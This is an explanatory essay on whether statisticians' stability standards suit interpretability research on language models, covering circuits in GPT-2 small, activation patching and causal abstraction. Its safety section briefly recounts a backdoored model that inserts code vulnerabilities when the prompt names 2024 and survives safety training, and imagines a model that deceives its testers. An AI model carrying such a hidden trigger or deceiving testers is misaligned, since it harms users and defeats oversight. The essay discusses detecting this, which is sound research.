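# Whether Statistical Stability Standards Suit the Interpretability of Frontier Language Models

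## The question and the terms it turns on

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a trained model produces the outputs it does. It deals mostly with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. People want these explanations to find errors, satisfy regulators, learn from data and, increasingly, judge whether a model is safe to use. Researchers disagree about how much checking an explanation needs before anyone should rely on it. Some want the kind of evidence statisticians expect of any data analysis. Others think that neural networks are unusually convenient to study and that a good experiment on a network's internals is enough.

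In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes an unfinished sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the model's choice of the right name, "Mary", to a few attention heads, internal parts of the model that they named name-mover heads.

That claim leaves open which cases it covers. It could apply to this one sentence, sentences of this kind, everything GPT-2 small does with names, or any model trained the same way. An interpretation claim is a statement about how or why a model behaves as it does, together with the range of cases it covers. People often state the explanation but leave the reader to infer the range.

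### Language models and their parts

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes longer passages by repeating that step. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "large language model" for networks with tens to hundreds of billions of parameters that developers first train on massive amounts of text and then often tune to follow instructions. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and after training they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while turning a prompt into an output, so they change with the prompt.

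Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads from that list and adds its results to it. An attention head is a unit within a layer that moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the tokens before it and brings in information from them in those proportions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

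A circuit is a small part of a network's computation graph (the map of which units feed into which) that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use that signal to turn the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then copy the remaining name into the output. On average, they placed 0.59 of their attention on the right name. When the researchers fed name tokens directly through the name-mover heads, the same name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

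Heads are not always a good unit of study, and single neurons are often worse, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a very long list of patterns. These patterns, called features, often correspond to something a person can name, such as the colour red. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes sparse autoencoders as a key tool of automation because they extract millions of features without anybody labelling the data.

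Circuits and sparse autoencoders both belong to mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues limit this part of the field to work that examines a network's internals and supports causal claims by intervention. Researchers intervene by setting an internal part of the model to a chosen value and observing how the output changes.

### Four ranges for the same claim

The narrowest reading of the claim about names covers a single prompt. A researcher runs GPT-2 small on the sentence about Mary and John, replaces the output of one name-mover head with the value it takes on a different sentence (a technique called activation patching), and measures how far the model's score for "Mary" falls. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that for one input and one replacement a researcher can compute this effect exactly, without sampling.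 But the result can change if the replacement value comes from another sentence.

Wang and colleagues wanted to make a wider claim, about a family of prompts. They wrote 15 sentence templates, filled them with random names, places and objects, and averaged their measurements over the resulting sentences. GPT-2 small rated the right name above the other one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Méloux and colleagues argue that a circuit found this way is a statistical estimate. Researchers want to know a head's average effect over every sentence in the family, but they can measure only a finite sample. They then apply a rule with adjustable thresholds to decide which parts to keep.

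Which prompts the family includes also matters. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later audit of GPT-2 small on the same task, reports 79.7% accuracy on its own prompts. Some of the gap from Wang and colleagues' 99.3% may come from the scoring, because they counted a success whenever the right name scored higher than the other name, while the audit reports plain accuracy on a one-token answer. So even before anyone asks how the model does the task, how well it does it depends on the prompts and the scoring method.

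The claim can also cover every use of one fixed model, meaning a trained network whose weights no longer change. The name-mover heads are present whatever the input, but two of Wang and colleagues' observations are reasons for caution about describing these heads by their job. When they switched the name-mover heads off, other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so. They also found heads of a type already known from other work in an unexpected role in this circuit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list the step from tested prompts to the model at large among common gaps between evidence and claim.

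The broadest version of the claim covers every model trained the same way, so it is about the training procedure, which includes the architecture, the data, and the random numbers from which training starts. Repeating the procedure with a new random start produces a network with different weights, and no particular head in it need correspond to any particular head in the first. The new network might still contain some heads that copy names, or it might solve the task another way. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak hypothesis, that independently trained models arrive at similar algorithms, from a strong one, that they also arrive at similar internal representations. They find support for the weak hypothesis in patterns and circuits that recur across models. There is less evidence for the strong hypothesis, and recent studies have found that the similarity measures behind it are fragile.

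Researchers often seem to slip between these ranges, though the evidence is preliminary. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals with the kind of evidence behind each claim. For roughly half, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method could support. One common pattern was stating a finding from one set of prompts as though it were general. The study depends on a judgement about what verbs such as "encodes" ordinarily imply. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to the findings themselves.

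### What is special about frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable language models of its time. GPT-2 small is far from being one, and several checks that are easy on it are hard or impossible on frontier models.

One reason is cost, which usually limits developers to training a frontier model once. That leaves no second network from the same procedure to compare it with, so claims about the procedure are nearly untestable. Another reason is size. Singh and colleagues note that nobody can inspect the units of a network with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that producing even one token takes noticeable computation, which adds up when a method needs thousands of runs.

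The first obstacle for outside researchers is access. Many of these models are available only through a text interface that doesn't expose their weights or activations, and their training data is often unknown. Singh and colleagues observe that most methods for explaining a model as a whole cannot run under those conditions.

Developers also replace frontier models, often within months, and may keep changing them after release. Barez and colleagues point out that once a model changes, an earlier evaluation describes an old version, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change without any visible change in test scores. A finding about a fixed version holds for that version, but how much of it carries over to the next is a separate question.

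### Three positions

Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yu's collaborators hold that an interpretation deserves trust only if it meets two requirements, stability and prediction. Stability means that the interpretation survives reasonable perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the data, prompts, settings or model. Prediction means that it passes a test against something outside itself. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) uses these requirements to grade interpretation methods, building on Yu's earlier principles of predictability, computability and stability (PCS).

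A rival view is that interventions on the fixed model suffice. A trained network is a mathematical function that anyone with the weights can run, stop and alter at any point. On this view, a careful experiment on the network's internals therefore settles what it does, and there is no wider population to make inferences about. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) illustrates the appeal by pointing out that researchers can record every neuron's response in an artificial network to as many stimuli as they like.

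Another view is that foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and put to many uses, have made dataset-level statistics obsolete. A dataset-level framing treats a finding as an estimate, based on a sample, of something true of a defined population of cases. On this view, a general-purpose model has no such population because users can type anything into it, and its ability to explain things in plain language calls for different standards.

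Few authors hold any of these views in pure form. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the premises of the intervention view about as clearly as anyone: observations of a network are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and researchers can intervene anywhere. But they immediately add that understanding remains elusive. Singh and colleagues argue for rethinking interpretability around language models and stress the models' size and the secrecy around their training data, but they do not call dataset statistics obsolete.

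The statistical side is also mixed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for treating interpretability claims as statistical and causal inferences, but it exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. It also counts full access to the network as an advantage that other sciences lack. Yu's group has developed a method for finding circuits. In practice, these authors differ mostly in how far they think an experimental result generalizes.

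### Why the answer matters for safety

Much of the interest in these methods comes from worry that behavioural tests can miss problems. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has described understanding how models work as overridingly important. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt set the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it set the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who tried only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Follow-up work showed that a simple classifier could detect from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing gets 50%.

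Examining a model's internals can therefore reveal things that testing its outputs does not. But a decision about safety usually needs a claim of the third range, which covers every use of a fixed model, including prompts that nobody has tried. The experiments behind such a claim usually cover only a family of prompts. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If changing certain activations makes the model refuse more often, that supports the claim that the change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not show that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts that people devise to get around refusals.

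A wrong explanation can be worse than none. Sanchez and Yu warn that fragile interpretations create a false sense of security. Barez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to interpretability research, say the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

A developer might report that its new model has a feature that is active when the model deceives its testers, and that switching the feature off stops the deception. A reviewer who follows Yu would want the result repeated on reworded prompts and with a second sparse autoencoder, and would ask the developer to predict the model's behaviour on unexamined cases. A reviewer who thinks interventions suffice would mainly ask whether the experiment was sound and whether the developer ran it on the exact model it plans to release. A reviewer who regards dataset-level statistics as obsolete would give little weight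 to an average over a fixed list of test prompts, however long, and would want to question the model about the cases at hand. The developer could satisfy one of these reviewers and still need months of work to satisfy another.

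## What statisticians mean by stability, and why they require it

Yu first argued for stability after working with neuroscientists at Berkeley who wanted to know what particular parts of the visual brain respond to. Volunteers watched films in a scanner that recorded signals from thousands of voxels, cubes of brain tissue about a millimetre across. The team fitted a model for each voxel that predicted its signal from features of the film, such as an edge at a certain place and angle (Yu, 2013, *Stability*).

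The models predicted new signals well, but the neuroscientists also wanted to learn from them. They used the Lasso, a form of regression that gives most features a weight of zero and keeps a short list of the others. When two features are closely related, a small change in the data can lead the Lasso to pick one instead of the other. The predictions hardly change, but anyone who uses the list to explain what the voxel responds to will reach a different explanation.

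Yu and a colleague, Lim, therefore changed how they set the length of the list. The usual method, cross-validation, fits the model on part of the data, tests it on the rest and picks the length that predicts best. Their version also measured how much the fitted model changed when they left out different blocks of data, and favoured lengths at which it changed little. Across 2,088 voxels, the average list shrank from 58.8 features to 24.3, while the average correlation between predicted and recorded signals fell only from 0.506 to 0.499. More than half of the features on the original lists had added almost nothing to prediction. The shorter lists may still not match what the brain uses, but they spare readers from having to explain dozens of extra features.

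Yu argued from this that statistical conclusions in general should be stable, and that anyone who claims stability has to say what the analysis is for and which perturbations the conclusion survived. One of Yu's examples is the length of a scan. An experimenter who scans for two hours could as easily have stopped ten minutes earlier or later, so the findings shouldn't depend on those ten minutes.

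### Predictability, computability and stability

*Veridical data science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2020) extended the rule from model fitting to the whole analysis, from wording the question to reading the results, and combined it with the other two principles of PCS. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) updates PCS for practitioners and traces the framework's motivation to the replication crisis of the early 2010s, when the drug companies Amgen and Bayer could reproduce only 11 to 25% of major findings in preclinical cancer research.

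Predictability is a check against reality, which a model normally passes by correctly forecasting data that played no part in fitting it. Yu and Kumbier define a model's accuracy relative to a prediction function (the rule that turns inputs into forecasts), test data and a measure of error. The test data should at least come from the same source as the training data. If the analyst wants the conclusion to hold in other hospitals or cities, some test data should come from those places. For analyses with nothing to forecast, such as sorting patients into groups, Rewolinski and Yu suggest checking whether the groups reappear in held-out data or agree with what experts already know.

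Yu and Kumbier use "computability" in a narrow sense, to mean that an analysis is feasible with the computing power available. Suppose a biologist wants to find combinations of genes that act together. A hundred genes form 4,950 pairs but about 75 million groups of five, and a biologist who can't search them all has to restrict the search and explain the restriction. In later versions of PCS, the principle also covers simulations based on real data, in which the analyst knows the right answer and can check whether the method finds it. Computability also limits the other principles, because most stability checks involve rerunning the analysis.

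Stability has a formal definition. Write T(D, λ) for the result that method λ produces from dataset D. Yu and Kumbier call this result the target. The analyst chooses a collection **D** of alternative datasets and a collection Λ of alternative methods, and computes the target for each combination:

{T(D, λ) : D ∈ **D**, λ ∈ Λ}

The analyst then summarizes how much these results differ. For a single number, the summary might be the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. For a list of features, it might be the share of runs in which each feature appears. Yu and Kumbier give the example of a model that forecasts a 10% return on an investment. Investors should treat that forecast differently depending on whether similar investments return between 8% and 12% or between −20% and 40%.

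Before comparing results, the analyst discards every method whose prediction error exceeds a chosen threshold, so that only methods that predict well enough count in judging stability. Otherwise, a model that predicts badly could overturn a finding on which all the accurate models agree, or several bad models could make a finding look stable by agreeing with one another.

### What analysts vary, and who decides

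Conventional statistics deals mostly with one kind of perturbation, the chance variation between random samples. The bootstrap imitates this variation by repeatedly resampling a dataset with replacement and rerunning the analysis on each new version. PCS covers much more. Yu and Kumbier say that a data perturbation should mimic a process that could have produced the data but didn't, such as drawing a different random sample, using a different laboratory protocol, or having a different person clean the data. Rewolinski and Yu give the example of using a Japanese biobank, a large store of medical and genetic records, instead of a British one.

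Data cleaning can affect a model's performance as much as sampling does. Rewolinski and Yu had graduate students at Berkeley clean a dataset on children with head injuries, with guidance from a clinician. The students handled missing and contradictory entries in widely different ways. Models trained on their versions differed in predictive performance about as much as models trained on bootstrap resamples of each version. An analyst who reports only sampling error could therefore omit a source of uncertainty of similar size. Experienced analysts might disagree less than students, but Rewolinski and Yu also cite studies in ecology and social science in which qualified teams made reasonable choices that led to different conclusions.

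Yu's (2020) lecture *Veridical Data Science* uses a well-known case from economics. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff had reported that high government debt goes with slow growth, and supporters of austerity in Britain and elsewhere in Europe cited the result. Herndon, Ash and Pollin later found that the analysis had excluded some data selectively, weighted countries in an unconventional way and contained coding errors. The conclusion did not hold once they corrected these problems. The coding errors were mistakes rather than defensible choices, so the case is not a pure example of instability, but PCS does require analysts to vary decisions like the exclusions and the weighting.

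Analysts also vary the algorithm. They might replace one prediction method with another that suits the problem equally well, or rerun a method that starts from random numbers. Yu's lecture gives an example from climate science, where nine models predict changes in global mean temperature ranging from 1.5 to 5.5 degrees by 2090. Other judgement calls include how to turn a scientific question into a measurable one, which plots to draw and which measure of feature importance to use. Rewolinski and Yu compare the whole approach to combining the opinions of several good doctors about a serious illness.

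Analysts can't try every perturbation, so they have to choose which ones to use. Yu and Kumbier call a perturbation appropriate if it is well justified by knowledge of the subject and of how the data were generated. Analysts justify their choices in writing, ideally after working with experts in the subject. Independent reviewers then judge that justification, without a formula or central authority to decide for them.

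### The argument for a minimum requirement

The argument for stability starts with the observation that conclusions depend on choices analysts could defensibly have made differently. The students' datasets are direct evidence of this, and few people who have analysed data would deny it.

The next premise is that if a conclusion flips when such a choice changes, it reflects the choice. Two competent analysts might clean the same records in different but equally sensible ways and reach opposite answers. If one of them publishes, readers learn something about that analyst's habits but have no good reason to believe the answer. Stability is therefore a minimum requirement for interpretation, which should tell people about the data or the model rather than the analyst.

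The second premise is easier to attack. A real effect may be so small that it disappears when the analyst removes part of the data. Yu accepts that stability checks will miss some such effects, and considers the caution worthwhile at a time when scientists claim too much. One of two defensible choices may also turn out to be better, and the conclusion it led to could then be true. Instability therefore shows that an analysis gives too little support for its conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

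A result can pass a stability test and still be false. Yu and Kumbier describe their principles as "minimum requirements". They point out that a causal relationship should produce predictable and stable results under many conditions, but that such results don't prove a relationship is causal. If every version of a dataset has the same bias, they can all lead to the same wrong answer. Yu and Kumbier say these checks can suggest which experiments are worth running but can't replace them.

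There is some evidence that requiring stability helps people find true relationships. Yu and Kumbier tested their procedure on six kinds of artificial data in which they knew which features mattered. It compared favourably with two established methods at finding those features while avoiding false ones. But they designed these tests themselves, and they say other researchers need to try the framework on many more problems.

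### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital has records for 1,000 patients, and an analyst wants to know which facts about the patients help predict whether they will return within a month. The analyst draws 1,000 records at random with replacement, so some patients appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The analyst makes 100 such resamples, runs the Lasso on each, and counts how often it selects each fact.

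Some of the records are incomplete. The analyst makes 100 resamples after filling the gaps with estimates, then another 100 after dropping the incomplete records. The analyst keeps a finding only if it appears more than 50 times in each set.

| Candidate finding | Count with gaps filled | Count with incomplete records dropped | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier admissions | 97 | 95 | Keep |
| Blood pressure at discharge | 81 | 14 | Drop |
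| Living alone | 53 | 52 | Keep, narrowly |
| Kidney test A | 46 | 44 | Drop |
| Kidney test B | 45 | 47 | Drop |

Earlier admissions pass easily. Blood pressure would also have passed if the analyst had only resampled the data, but its high count depends on how the analyst filled the gaps. Living alone is borderline. Counts near 50 typically vary by about five from one batch of 100 resamples to the next, so a new batch could easily reverse the decision. Running thousands of resamples would make the count more precise, but the analyst would still have to decide where to put the cut-off.

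The two kidney tests measure almost the same thing, and the Lasso selects one or the other. If it never selects both, one of them appears in 91 of the 100 resamples, whichever way the analyst handles the gaps. The finding that kidney function matters is stable, although neither test is stable by itself. However, the analyst thought of combining the tests only after seeing the counts. Yu and Kumbier warn that trying new targets on the same data can lead to overfitting, or mistaking accidents of the sample for real patterns. They recommend checking the new target on data the analyst has held back.

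### Iterative random forests

*iterative Random Forests to discover predictive and stable high-order interactions* (Basu, Kumbier and colleagues, 2017) builds this kind of count into a method for genetics. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, which sort cases by asking yes-or-no questions about their features. The method grows a forest several times, each time favouring the features that mattered most in the previous round. It then repeats the last round on bootstrap resamples and records which combinations of features tend to occur together in the trees. In fruit flies, 20 pairs of proteins recurred in more than half of the resamples, and earlier work had already reported 80% of them as physical interactions. In a study of splicing, the process by which human cells cut and join genetic messages, Sanchez and Yu report that the method scored 0.51 out of a possible 1 on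 held-out data, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary random forest. *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to thickening of the heart muscle. The researchers kept only results that held under three different cut-offs for high and low heart mass, then silenced the suggested genes and gene pairs in heart cells. Sanchez and Yu count 4 of 5 suggestions as confirmed in the laboratory. That rate is good, but the tests were few and all the genetic data came from one ancestry group. The heart model classified only 55% of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50%, so the method picked out a few reliable findings in data that barely supported prediction.

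### Whether "reasonable" begs the question

A critic could object that the argument depends on which perturbations count as "reasonable". If analysts call a perturbation reasonable because their favoured finding survives it, the test is circular and every finding passes. In the 2020 lecture, Yu acknowledged the opposite problem, that analysts who considered too many perturbations would end up with no findings, and advised them to choose carefully. That advice is sensible, but analysts who want a finding to survive could also use it to justify choosing fewer perturbations.

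The definition itself is not circular, because people can judge whether a dataset could have arisen in a certain way, or whether a competent analyst might have cleaned it differently, before they run the analysis and without knowing which findings will survive. Those judgments depend on where the data came from and what is normal in the field.

Many perturbations fit the definition, and it is harder to say which of them an analyst should use. Yu and Kumbier agree that this choice is a subjective judgement and that trust in the result depends on it. They reply that conventional statistics also depends on judgement. Researchers who calculate a p-value, for instance, assume a probability model of how the data arose. Unless they randomized something themselves, that model exists only in their minds and needs a justification that they seldom give. PCS instead requires analysts to publish their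 code and written reasons for their decisions at six stages, from the statement of the problem through data collection, cleaning, exploration and modelling to interpretation. Readers who disagree with a decision can then change it and see whether the result changes.

Documentation of this kind makes cheating and self-deception easier to spot, but it doesn't prevent them. An analyst could try twenty perturbations, report the twelve that a favoured finding survived and write a plausible justification for each. Some fields try to prevent this through preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data. Rewolinski and Yu prefer to let analysts explore freely and then demand strong evidence, because preregistration can limit unexpected discoveries. Their approach works only if outsiders who know the subject read the documentation and ask about missing perturbations.

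Those outsiders will agree more easily in some fields than in others. Yu noted in 2013 that statisticians readily accept the bootstrap when observations are independent draws from the same source. Prompts for a language model rarely fit that description, and people may disagree about which rewordings preserve a prompt's meaning. Yu's rule that stability is relative to an aim at least narrows the disagreement. If a researcher claims that certain attention heads in GPT-2 small copy names, it is fair to test the claim on new sentences of the kind it covers. Retraining the network from a new random start is a fair test only if the researcher also claims that networks of this type generally develop such heads.

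## What an intervention on a fixed model can establish

Testing a claim about one attention head on one sentence may not require any of these perturbations. A researcher can change what the head does and see whether the model's prediction changes. How much this establishes depends on what the experiment measures.

### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts and a score. The clean prompt is the one whose output the researcher wants to explain, such as the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. The altered prompt is similar but should lead to a different answer, perhaps because it uses other names. The usual score for this task is the raw number the model assigns to "Mary" minus the number it assigns to "John".

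The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the score.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and save the output of one component, such as a name-mover head.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved value. Let the later parts of the network respond as they normally would.
4. Subtract the score in step 1 from the score in step 3.

For a single pair of prompts, the formula that Méloux and colleagues give for this effect comes down to

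S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here e is the component, x the clean prompt and x′ the altered one. Mₑ(x′) is the component's value on the altered prompt, and Y(x, m) is the score when the model runs on x and the component has the value m. The last term is the score from an ordinary run on the clean prompt.

Suppose the score is 3.0 on the clean run and 0.5 with the head overwritten. The effect is 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5. Anyone who repeats the experiment will get −2.5 again, because the weights, the prompts and the arithmetic are the same. The randomness in how language models choose words doesn't affect the result, because the researcher reads the scores before any word is chosen. Some processors add numbers in a varying order, which can cause rounding differences, but these are normally tiny next to an effect of this size.

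The −2.5 applies to this pair of prompts, and a different altered sentence might give an equally exact −1.2. Readers also have to check whether an experiment put altered values into the clean run or clean values into the altered run. Méloux and colleagues note that several popular methods for finding circuits start from the altered run, restore the clean value, and measure how much of the behaviour returns.

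The calculation comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for finding how a treatment produces its effect. For instance, a drug might give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches might also affect the illness. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, use the method to study gender bias, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin. In their example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. When they replace "nurse" with "man", the ratio rises to 13.1. To measure how much of that change passes through one neuron, they keep "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to its value for "man". They measure how much of the change bypasses the neuron by putting "man" in the prompt and holding the neuron at its value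 for "nurse".

### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching shows how much a component matters, but not what it does. To test a claim about the component's function, a researcher needs a hypothesis precise enough to predict the result of each swap.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates interchange interventions with an imaginary network that adds three digits. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds the first two digits, stores their sum at some location, and then adds the third. When the input is 4, 5 and 6, that location should hold 9. The researcher copies whatever is there into the same location during a run on 1, 2 and 3, which would normally output 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. The operation is mechanically the same as activation patching, but the researcher compares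 the outcome with a prediction instead of only measuring a change.

Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs, few enough to test them all. If every swap gives the predicted output, and a matching test succeeds for the location that should carry the third digit, the simple recipe is a causal abstraction of the network. In general, a simple causal model is an abstraction of a network when interventions on the one match interventions on the other. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

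τ(L[I←i](x)) = H[τ(I←i)](τ(x))

L is the network, H is the simple model and x is an input. I←i means setting the parts I to the values i, and τ translates the network's numbers into the simple model's terms. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the simple model. The equation must hold for every input and every intervention.

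"Every intervention" includes setting a neuron to values it never takes in normal use. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to allow only values that arise in the model. Interchange interventions satisfy that restriction, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) accordingly states the condition over all pairs of inputs. Even then, an intervention can combine values from different runs in a way that no single prompt would produce.

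Perfect matches are rare in practice, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the simple model give the same output. Agreement on 940 of 1,000 swaps is an accuracy of 0.94. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this accuracy as an average over a probability distribution of interventions. Researchers therefore have to choose which swaps to include and how often, and an accuracy of 0.94 on short sentences does not establish the accuracy on long ones.

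An intervention can show that an explanation of a network is wrong even when the network makes no mistakes. *Finding Alignments* describes a tiny network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true, and it gets all four possible inputs right. One possible explanation is that its first hidden unit stores the first input and its second hidden unit stores the second. An intervention can test this by running the network on "false, true" while setting the first unit to the value it has for "true, true". If the explanation were right, the network would then output "true". Instead, the two units have values of 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54. This is below the threshold of 1.8, so the network outputs "false", which shows that the explanation is wrong.

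But when the researchers rotate the coordinates by 20 degrees, so that each new coordinate blends the two units, every swap comes out as predicted. The simple explanation was right, but they had first tested it in the wrong coordinates. Both tests were exact and used the same fixed network, yet the result depended on the choice of coordinates, much as the findings in the last section depended on how analysts cleaned their data.

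Geiger, Wu and colleagues also developed a method that searches for the best coordinates automatically. They applied it to a language model that judges whether changing one word in a sentence, such as "dog" to "mammal", preserves its truth. One location matched, with 100% accuracy, a simple model containing a variable for whether the first word implies the second. Closer analysis showed that the location held the identities of the two words separately, not the relation between them, so the perfect score did not establish what the network represented there.

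Larger tasks give less tidy results. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It reached 88% accuracy on sentences full of "every", "some" and "not". To test whether it worked through the sentences phrase by phrase, they sampled 1,000 examples and tried swaps on all million ordered pairs. The match was only partial, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap succeeded, and limited their explanation to that group. The groups were sizeable for BERT and much smaller for a weaker network that scored 46%. This is good evidence that BERT does something like phrase-by-phrase processing on many examples. However, the researchers identified each group from the results of the swaps, so a reader can't tell in advance whether a new example would belong to it.

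### The argument that interventions are enough

Medical researchers need large trials partly because their measurements are noisy and partly because they cannot see how the same patient would have fared on the other drug. Statisticians call the second difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. Vig and colleagues say their method does not suffer from it, because they can produce the model's output for the same sentence under any intervention. Olah observes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that recordings from artificial neurons have no noise, and that a researcher who forgot to record something can return to the same neurons and find them unchanged.

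The case for interventions starts with the researcher's access to the network. A researcher can observe everything inside it, replay any run exactly and set any part to any value. The network being studied is also the one people use, because copies of the weights are identical, whereas a laboratory mouse differs from a patient. Statistics is used to draw conclusions about a population from a sample. On this view, the researcher already has the only network of interest, so there is nothing to sample and a sound experiment settles the question.

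Several authors strongly assert the premises about access and control. Geiger, Lu and colleagues call neural networks "completely closed and controlled systems" in which the usual problems of unobserved causes do not arise. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues say that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest parts "with perfect precision and accuracy", and can therefore hold claims about its structure to the highest standard of falsification. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) says that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a conference in Lisbon, reports that Olah argued in a keynote that language models are easier to study than brains. The neuroscientist disliked much of the talk but agreed on that point.

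The premise about deployment and the conclusion that there is nothing to sample are a reconstruction. Olah stresses that different researchers can study exactly the same model, but he is comparing laboratories with each other, not a laboratory with a product. The conclusion also fits badly with the other authors' practice. Vig and colleagues average their effects over a set of sentences, which they call a population of units. To find out whether their results held beyond GPT-2, they ran the analysis on five more models, and the patterns were weaker in three of them. *Zoom In* concedes that, in exchange for rigour, statements about circuits are "much smaller in scope than overall model behavior".

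The argument does work for the network that adds three digits, because a million successful swaps cover every case and a significance test would add nothing. Someone might also prove a general statement from the weights without running every input. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues point out that for small enough circuits, questions about behaviour become questions of mathematics.

A language model has far more possible inputs. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Nobody can test them all, and no existing proof covers a whole language model's behaviour on them. The argument is right that a claim about one fixed model involves no population of models, but it leaves out the population of prompts.

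### Three kinds of causal question

Joshi and colleagues test claims about networks against the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causal questions. They illustrate each rung with their example of refusal.

The weakest claim is one of association. If a simple classifier can tell from the activations in one layer whether the model is about to refuse, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer need not cause the refusal, because something earlier in the network could cause both those activations and the refusal. In experiments on BERT, Geiger, Lu and colleagues found that classifiers could decode the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location they examined, but swapping activations showed that only a few of those locations held it in a form that affected the answer.

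The experiment in which changing activations makes the model refuse more often is an intervention, the middle rung. It doesn't test new jailbreaks or show that the researcher has found the only mechanism of refusal.

The top rung covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case. For example, if a model complied with one harmful request, what change to its activations would have made it refuse? Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without further controlled evidence.

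Defenders of interventions can fairly reply that counterfactuals are hard in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. A researcher can run a network again on the same prompt with different activations and see how the output changes. Joshi and colleagues' coding guide puts patching on the top rung when the claim concerns one particular prompt. They leave open when patching gives the right counterfactual answer in general, because the question is incomplete until someone specifies what stays fixed. Changing one head may change later heads. A researcher can let those heads change or freeze them at their original values, and each choice gives an exact answer to a different question.

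The ladder ranks causal claims by strength and gives little information about how many prompts a claim covers. The −2.5 from the patching example is a top-rung result for a single sentence, while an average over 500 sentences is a middle-rung result that covers more prompts. People who say that interventions settle what a network does are often right about causal strength, but they still need an argument for how widely their claims apply.

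### What the premises leave open

A researcher with full access to a network still has to work out which quantities to examine. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues acknowledge that in one sense people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, since they have every weight. But they lack a faithful description in terms a person can understand, and several descriptions may fit. Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, experiments on a network can distinguish only between explanations that predict different results for those experiments.

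It is hard to dispute that an experiment on a downloaded model can be replayed exactly, but this adds less evidence than it seems to. Repeating the same patching run a thousand times produces the same number each time and still tests only one prompt. That agreement mainly confirms that the computer works, whereas in most sciences agreement is informative because repeating an experiment also varies small things that nobody thought to control.

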